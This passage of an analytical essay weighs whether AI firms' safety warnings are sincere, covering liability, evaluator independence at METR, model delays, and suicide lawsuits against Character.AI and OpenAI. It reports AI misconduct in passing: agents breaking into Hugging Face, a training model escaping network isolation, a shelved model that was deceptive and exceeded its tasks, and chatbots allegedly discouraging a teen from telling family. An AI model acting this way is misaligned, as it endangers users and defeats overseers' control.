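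Sacks also can't use his test to tell a sincere company from a greedy one. If slowing down is good business, as he says, then a company that slows down hasn't shown that it cares about anything else. He can still reasonably welcome the slowdown.

### The missing word in the first essay

In a Townhall column in September, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson made a sharper criticism, that Amodei had asked for a cheap form of accountability and left out a more expensive one. The first essay calls for audits but doesn't mention product liability. Audits are a fixed cost, which favours large companies, while liability grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic a good deal.

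Some Democrats had noticed something similar. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna replied to the first essay by demanding civil and criminal liability for companies whose AI breaks the law.

Amodei answered them in his second essay, writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees. Amodei also opposed broad federal preemption, so that states could go further. A company that wanted a federal licence to protect it from liability and stricter state laws would have asked for the reverse on both points. OpenAI did support a liability shield in Illinois that spring.

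Still, the answer came eleven weeks after the criticism, and it would keep a liability that already exists. Reasonable care is also a fairly gentle standard, because an injured person has to show that the company was careless, while strict liability requires showing only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Amodei did not ask for anything like the European Union's strict liability rules, which were due to start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

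The fixed-cost argument is weaker than Erickson thinks, because Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Meta is the competitor most exposed to it, since Erickson estimates that its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the law required safeguards against misuse at a given level of capability, a developer that lets anyone download its model might be unable to comply, because users can remove the safeguards. Anthropic would gain from that, but if the misuse is dangerous enough, stopping such releases would also be the purpose of the rule.

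### Who pays the people who check

Erickson also wrote that the people who own Anthropic fund the movement that demands its regulation. Public records show that this is partly true.

Anthropic announced its first large investment round, of 124 million dollars, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it. The announcement lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, only as a participant, so Erickson is wrong that Moskovitz led the round. (Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of his column.)

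Both men give heavily to AI safety work, Tallinn partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

The personal ties are close too. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI 30 million dollars in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now his wife, who later co-founded Anthropic. He has since joined the company.

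A Substack author, Kevin Bass, went further and claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help pay for METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check the claim, but it collects relevant figures. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later put it at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. The stake would be worth up to 7.7 billion dollars at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of 965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation, with "no personal benefit". The head of Coefficient Giving said that the shares hadn't literally gone to his organisation.

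Moskovitz's reply addresses greed but not the whole conflict of interest. A foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares can give away more when their price rises, so its staff have a reason to want Anthropic to do well even if nobody gets richer.

METR says it takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees. It raised 71 million dollars in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Its donors include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, as well as organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded work on AI risk. Packard and Pew are not closely connected to Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences is closer, since its co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

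Money may not be the main problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't one, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

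METR has better terms of access than that suggests. Since October, six METR employees have had desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and access to its internal systems, except for model architecture and customer data. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may object to in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The same report says that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that each company still chooses its own evaluators.

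Anthropic's stated conditions for an evaluator include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR probably meets the financial condition. It is doubtful that METR meets the operational one, because it can't do its work without AI companies' permission and the large amounts of free model use they give it.

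METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and members of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted report. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused, saying the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). She conceded that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

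None of this shows that a donor has told METR what to write, but letting a bank pick its own examiners would be a bad idea even if they were honest. If Congress wrote Amodei's second principle into law, an agency would do the testing or authorise others to do it. That would remove some of the problem, but there would still be few experts who have never shared an office with anyone from the industry.

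Critics make a similar charge about Congress. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, where some of them work on AI. The funding is well documented, but the claim that the fellows steer legislation for Anthropic's benefit is an inference, and Congress has passed no law that would illustrate it. In December 2023, Politico also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society, so any inference from funding to influence over policy would apply to both sides.

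The best evidence against central control, or a campaign by Anthropic's investors on its behalf, is that some recipients of the money oppose what the company is doing. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit the superintelligence that Anthropic is trying to build. Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, thinks that building it would kill everyone. Erickson himself reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's attack on Anthropic belonged to people whose groups get money through Tallinn's fund.

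The network could still help Anthropic without following its instructions. Donors who fear AI tend to support researchers who fear AI, and officials who rely on those researchers may hear too little from anyone else. This is what Kwak calls cultural capture, which is usually hard to prove.

### Does fear sell?

The claim that warnings serve as marketing does not depend on ties between critics and companies. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and recasts them as dangers. His examples included critics of social media who warned that it could control people's minds. Facebook sells advertising, so a reputation for controlling minds may help it sell ads. Vinsel faulted the critics for repeating the sales pitch without checking whether the product worked.

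Whatever the motive, anyone who warns that a chatbot may soon design plagues is also telling investors that the chatbot is impressive.

Vinsel's advice to check the product is still good, but it was a stronger objection to the warnings when the frightening abilities existed mainly in forecasts. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic wasn't inventing the danger, though some of the coverage probably exaggerated it.

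Amodei's essays contain some salesmanship. Quartz called his January 2026 essay a "positioning statement" and counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one possible reading of the September essay, but takes Amodei at his word.

That IPO (a company's first sale of shares to the public) took place on 19 November and was the largest on record. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The warnings plainly didn't deter investors. They may have helped, but nobody can know how the sale would have gone without them, and the company's revenue and models are a simpler explanation for the demand. Anthropic also repeatedly told investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety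 against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

The announcements of 30 November look like a better test, because Anthropic said that it would delay its next model and its shares rose the same day. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, puts the rise at about 9 per cent and the Bulgarian report puts it at 5, and both cite CNBC. These figures imply that the company's value rose by something like 80 to 150 billion dollars, so a cynic could say that the delay was profitable.

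However, Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it had built using Claude, and the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have bought Anthropic shares because of that news. Anthropic's shares had also swung widely in their first days of trading, so their rise that Monday is weak evidence. The announcement came eleven days after the offering, too late to raise the price Anthropic got for the shares it sold.

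A pure marketing campaign should also emphasize warnings that flatter the product, such as that the model is immensely powerful, over those that might put off corporate customers, such as that it may ignore instructions and attack a stranger's computers. Amodei gave both warnings, and admitted that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. This counts somewhat against the marketing claim, unless customers infer that a company that admits its faults is the safest to buy from.

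Amodei more or less says that he hopes to make good behaviour profitable. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic behaves responsibly and gains recruits and customers by doing so, which gives its competitors a reason to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. If the strategy works, outsiders can no longer tell from Anthropic's profits whether his concern for safety is sincere.

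### Delays, pauses and shelved models

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to make it. Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or purely commercial. If a sincere company would have a 60 per cent chance of delaying a model and a commercial one a 20 per cent chance, a delay should raise the reader's belief in Anthropic's sincerity from 50 to 75 per cent. If both would have a 60 per cent chance, a delay should leave that belief at 50 per cent, however much it cost the company.

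The table lists the main choices of 2026. The details of OpenAI's choices come from its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* and Reuters. The details of Anthropic's November measures come from Mynavi News and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

| Choice | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations (April) | About two months, until it released a model of the same class with safeguards | A jump in hacking ability |
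| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (November) | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
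| Anthropic barred new frontier models from research on improving their successors (November) | 14 days for each model | No incident |

OpenAI's 11-day pause in training is the weakest evidence of motive. The company said that it paused "at a real competitive cost", and it probably did. But the model had got around OpenAI's network isolation through a configuration error, and a second attack on another company, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, would have been a legal and commercial disaster. Any competent management would have stopped the training until it found the error.

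OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence of a safety motive. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Businesses don't want to buy an agent like that, so Sacks's commercial explanation accounts for most of the decision. But companies have often released flawed models and fixed them later, and OpenAI gave up an October release while Google was bringing out new models, which must have hurt its business.

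Restricting a model can also bring a company attention. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November. The Mythos restriction also got plenty of attention, and it introduced Anthropic to the organisations that received the model. But it kept most paying customers from using Anthropic's best product for about two months. A commercial company might accept that trade, particularly if it feared being blamed for a wave of hacking.

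An earlier decision by Anthropic is harder to explain by commercial motives. The company had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a very large lead with the public. Anthropic got no publicity for its restraint at the time, because hardly anyone knew about it. But it may have underestimated what it was giving up, since even OpenAI's staff didn't expect ChatGPT to be so successful.

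The six-week delay is the most interesting of the recent choices because no accident forced it. Anthropic says it wants to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would halve a three-month lead over a rival.

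Several facts weaken the delay as evidence of Anthropic's motives. Smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic will probably recover part of the lost time. Better protection of the weights is also worth a lot to shareholders. The public learned of the November start date only when Anthropic announced that it had missed it. A company running late for ordinary reasons could describe the delay in the same words, though METR's on-site staff should be able to tell the difference.

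Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so the pause has cost it little so far.

The 14-day wait, which exempts research on safety and security, is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. Sacks could fairly ask why a company that thinks 60 days necessary doesn't wait 60 days itself. The answer is presumably that its rivals wouldn't, which is plausible but is also what one would expect from the theory of cartels.

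The transfer of staff may cost more than any of these. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Mynavi News reports that more than 100 further transfers were under way, while La Nación reports that the company had already moved more than 100 people. These engineers are among the most expensive in the world, and they had been working on the product. But part of their new work is useful to customers. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities, which a company that had just sold 81 billion dollars of shares would want to do anyway.

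Some advocates think all of this is far too little. Representative Greg Casar responded to the second essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also doubts that Anthropic has fully kept its promise to give evaluators employee-like access.

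I think the choices make it somewhat less likely that Anthropic's motives are purely commercial, but they are weaker evidence about the motives of OpenAI, whose restraint mostly followed accidents.

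## Deaths linked to chatbots: court records and health data

Since 2024, bereaved parents have sued AI companies over deaths that they link to chatbots, and in 2026 state governments sued too. Neither the parents nor the states sell AI, so they have nothing to gain from a licence that keeps out a frontier developer's competitors. Their other interests, such as damages, lawyers' fees or an attorney general's next election, would lead them to exaggerate a company's faults rather than protect it. Most of their claims about the chatbots are still allegations, because the best-known cases have settled or have not reached trial.

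### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app that offers companion chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that the company failed to stop her son from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

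Her account appears in more detail in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the order that let most of her case go ahead. Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months of downloading the app in April 2023. He withdrew to his bedroom and left a school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. She also alleged that:

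- app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children of 12 until August 2024;
- many of its characters insisted, when asked, that they were real people;
- some of them claimed to be licensed therapists;
- some had sexualised conversations with Sewell;
- in the last exchange before his death, a character he believed he loved asked him to "come home".

Garcia sued Google because of the app's history. Shazeer and De Freitas had built an earlier chatbot at Google and wanted to release it in 2021, but the company refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and founded Character Technologies. In August 2024, Google rehired both men in a $2.7 billion licensing deal. If Garcia's account is right, Google had recognised a present harm before the app existed.

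### The ruling of May 2025

The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway's ruling therefore shows which defences she was willing to accept before seeing any evidence, but it doesn't establish what the chatbot did to Sewell.

| Defence | Conway's answer |
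|---|---|
| The First Amendment protects the chatbot's output, because users have a right to receive it | The company may argue on its users' behalf, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage" |
| The app is a service, and product liability covers only products | It is a product as far as the claims concern its design, such as missing age checks, but not as far as they concern the ideas in the conversations |
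| The company owed Sewell no legal duty | By releasing the app, it created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control |
| Google neither made nor distributed the app | If Garcia's allegations are true, Google could be liable for supplying a component and for aiding the company |

Conway rejected outright only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. She thought the alleged conduct didn't meet Florida's standard for outrageousness and was directed at Sewell, not his mother. Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

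Many precedents supported the speech defence. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts had consistently dismissed such claims against media and technology companies, even when the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. The developers' lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to the Free Speech Center.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, called the ruling extremely dangerous for the industry. He thinks words strung together are speech by definition, whoever or whatever produced them. He also rejects the line between an app's design and its content, because nobody can discuss a defect in a chatbot without discussing what it says. That objection is a good one, because although a missing age check is fairly clearly a matter of design,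 a chatbot that tells a boy it loves him involves both design and content.

Goldman also worried that liability would reduce competition. A company liable for whatever others build with its model may stop supplying outsiders and sell only its own products, which would further concentrate an already concentrated industry. Liability might therefore protect large companies, even though Erickson thought it would cost Anthropic more than audits would.

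A court has since accepted the distinction between design and content in a social media case. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had done harm regardless of the content. Meta expects to win on appeal. Social media companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That defence looks weaker for a chatbot, because it writes its own messages.

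### Settlements and a bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that the Florida filing described a "mediated settlement in principle". The Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the terms were secret and judges still had to approve them.

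Such settlements normally end with a judge dismissing the case, which isn't a finding for either side. Garcia's case settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial over a dead child would hurt it even if it won. A settlement also makes the public less likely to see the company's internal documents.

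Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court protection while it reorganises or finds a buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Kentucky had sued the company in January, alleging that its chatbots led children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania had sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

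The deaths are probably only part of the reason for the bankruptcy. The company had also faced copyright claims over characters that users created, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). It still had more than 20 million monthly users, and said it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They brought seven claims, including wrongful death, negligence, product liability and failure to warn consumers, according to Courthouse News.

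The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They say it at first encouraged him to think positively, but later gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his family and helped him draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm and that nobody acted. They say OpenAI had weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged before it launched GPT-4o, the model he used.

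OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It responded in November 2025 that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people he reached out to ignored him. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by pretending to be writing about a character. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI system.

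Both accounts could be largely true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give a dangerous answer the next time. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts weaken the claim that ChatGPT started his crisis, but it may still have made the crisis worse. The defence about a fictional character is weaker, because a safeguard that a 16-year-old can get around with a simple pretext may itself be a defect.

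In early 2026 California's courts put 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, under one judge through the coordination order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which described eight of the cases. Five of those eight concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and only two of the eight involve minors.

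In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). If the court agrees that ChatGPT isn't a product, the product liability claims will probably fail, though negligence claims might survive.

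No court has found a company liable in either Garcia's case or the Raines'. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* still treated it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Other suits by families

Some of the later suits concern people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate and hers have each sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit by Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the one in state court. The judge found the two suits different enough to proceed at once, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. A jury would also have to weigh Soelberg's years of struggling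 with alcohol.

OpenAI also faces suits over a mass shooting in Canada. The legal reporter Emily Field writes in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026) that on 18 November the company told a federal court it shouldn't have psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats. A fair argument for this position is that a company required to report threats would have to read a great many private conversations and would sometimes report people who were only venting.

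Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, sued in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) says Mathias had no history of mental illness, and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew Mathias into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If the evidence supports this account, the usual defence of an earlier illness won't be available. But it comes from the plaintiffs' side, and families often don't know what a teenager was going through. The group behind the suit, Tech Justice Law (2026), announced two others on the same day, for adults who say months of using ChatGPT left them with psychosis.

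### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, using the same theories of product liability and failure to warn as the families. Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their suits rest mainly on consumer laws, as the title of *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) indicates.

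According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They say its flattery and imitation of emotion were meant to make users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, a claim Montana also brings under its privacy law.

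In their wrongful-death suit, the Raines have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. A state suing under consumer law can usually win by proving that the company's claims about its product were misleading, even if nobody can establish what caused any particular death. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

The eight suits filed against OpenAI on one day are closer to one judgement that the company did wrong than to eight separate ones. The attorneys general coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The charges also resemble those that states had just settled with Meta, so the lawyers may have been reusing a strategy that worked.

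The complaints link present harms to catastrophic AI risk in one respect. They cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that OpenAI's agents can act against their users' intentions, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

### What OpenAI's numbers and chatbot tests show

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. It estimated that 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

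These figures measure distress among users, not harm done by ChatGPT. In US government surveys, about 1.4 per cent of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. OpenAI also produced the figures with its own detection methods, which outsiders can't check. But they show how often ChatGPT has to respond well to suicidal users.

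In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of answering each of 30 questions about suicide. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the riskiest category, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Gemini often declined to answer even harmless questions, such as requests for statistics, which could leave a worried parent without help.

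The test used single questions, whereas the Raines describe months of conversation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on the day they sued. In the post, the company admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. That October it said an updated model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate failures, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases.

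There is also evidence that chatbots help some people. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at risk of an eating disorder. They randomly chose who would use it for four weeks and who would wait. In the 2025 results, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression, significantly more than among those who waited. Waiting can be discouraging, which may have enlarged the difference. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when necessary, which nobody did for Adam Raine.

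The evidence about companion chatbots is weaker. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the chatbot Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but like the lawsuits, each describes one person's experience, and nobody knows what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

### How many deaths would occur anyway

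Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and their suicide rate is 14 per 100,000 a year, about the US average. If the chatbot had no effect, 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or about 270 a week. Some of them would have talked to the chatbot about suicide. If one in ten did, 1,400 deaths a year would have a distressing conversation on record, even though the chatbot caused none of them.

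The table shows how the number would change if the chatbot did have an effect.

| Effect on the suicide rate | Deaths a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | 13,300 | −700 |
| 1% lower | 13,860 | −140 |
| None | 14,000 | 0 |
| 1% higher | 14,140 | +140 |
| 5% higher | 14,700 | +700 |

Even if the underlying rate stayed constant, chance alone would move the yearly total by up to about 230 in either direction in 19 years out of 20. An extra 140 deaths would be a terrible harm, but the total would not reveal it. An extra 700 would be more than chance would normally produce, but might still be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that influences suicide. For example, the US suicide rate rose by about 4 per cent between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

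Chatbots could also contribute to some deaths and prevent others. A chatbot that contributed to 300 deaths and prevented 400 would lower the total number of deaths by 100, and the 300 families would still have grounds to sue. Most of the people it saved would not appear in court records, because a prevented death doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

Case reports can therefore show that a product failed without showing whether the overall suicide rate changed. If a transcript shows a chatbot discouraging a suicidal boy from talking to his parents, no comparison group is needed to conclude that the product failed. It is harder to establish that the failure caused his death. Neither 12 lawsuits nor 1,200 could show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

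A trial could in principle show whether chatbots affect the suicide rate, but it would have to be enormous. The Therabot trial followed 210 people for a month, and at the average suicide rate one would expect one suicide in about 400 trials of that size. By a rough calculation, a trial would have to follow around 12 million people in each group for a year to reliably detect a 10 per cent rise. OpenAI has enough users to compare two sets of safeguards on that scale, but it would need access to death records, and withholding a safeguard that probably works would be unethical.

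### The cover claim and the tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril, who argues that AI companies' talk of distant dangers is a cover, contrasts it with the tobacco industry's calls for more research. He traces the tobacco strategy to a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, and notes that experts for Meta and YouTube made a similar argument in 2026 when they called the evidence on addictive design too weak. He thinks the AI industry's approach is new, since even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

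He also says that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks, but by 2023 von der Leyen was talking about extinction, and she later pushed to weaken the AI Act. This shows that the policy discussion changed after the warnings, but AI also changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023. He adds that Musk had used the same trick before, promoting the hyperloop, an imagined transport system, to block a high-speed train in California. That example is weak because California went on building the railway.

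The court record doesn't fit his account very well. In the Garcia and Raine cases, the companies argued about free speech, earlier illness, terms of use and the meaning of "product". These are ordinary defences, much closer to the old tobacco strategy than to the new one. No company seems to have argued in court that the risk of AI causing human extinction made a teenager's death matter less. OpenAI responded to the Raines with a post about crisis resources, and Character.AI restricted use by minors.

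That doesn't refute the cover claim, because Kayser-Bril mainly describes how executives influence politicians and journalists. Critics can also contrast what companies tell the public with what they argue in court. OpenAI argued on 18 November 2026 that it did not have a therapist's duty to warn of violence, and 12 days later it published its statement on keeping people in control of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Google later argued that it wasn't responsible for a chatbot app whose founders it had rehired.

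The contrast is real, but almost any company contests lawsuits, including companies that never mention extinction. To support the cover claim, evidence would have to show that warnings about distant risks reduced a company's responsibility for present harms, or that its executives hoped they would. So far, safety promises seem to have increased OpenAI's legal exposure. The states describe these promises as part of a façade, and they include an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. This is presumably the company's 2023 promise to use a fifth of its computing power for work on controlling superintelligence. If so, the states are making something close to the cover claim in court, and a judge may have to consider it.

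### What the deaths say about the wider warnings

The lawsuits show that companies did not invent all the concern about AI safety. In written testimony to a Senate committee in September 2025, Garcia said that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). She was asking Congress to restrain the companies, and lawmakers in several states have since passed rules for companion chatbots. But few critics claim that companies invented all such concern. Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to get regulation, and he could be right even if every allegation against Character.AI is true.

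Some safety advocates connect the deaths to the risk of extinction, though the deaths don't show that extinction is likely. Nate Soares told the Guardian in September 2025 that Adam Raine's death illustrated the problem of controlling AI, because OpenAI had not wanted ChatGPT to behave as it did. He thinks more capable systems will also do things their makers never intended, with far worse results.

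The Raines, however, allege in their complaint that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", to validate whatever Adam said and keep him talking. If they are right, OpenAI could have made a different commercial choice, and liability would give it a reason to. Soares's explanation is that the companies don't know how to make their systems behave, in which case the problem may get worse as the systems improve. Both may be partly right, since a company can deliberately reward agreeable answers without foreseeing how far a model will go to agree with a user.

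Internal documents could help settle this, as they did for tobacco. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette makers to release millions of pages, which revealed what executives knew about smoking while they asked for more research. If the Raine case or one of the state suits reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to disclose what its staff knew about GPT-4o before the launch. Those documents could also show whether anyone at the company saw talk of distant dangers as a way to avoid questions about present ones.

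## Why child safety moved lawmakers further than catastrophic risk

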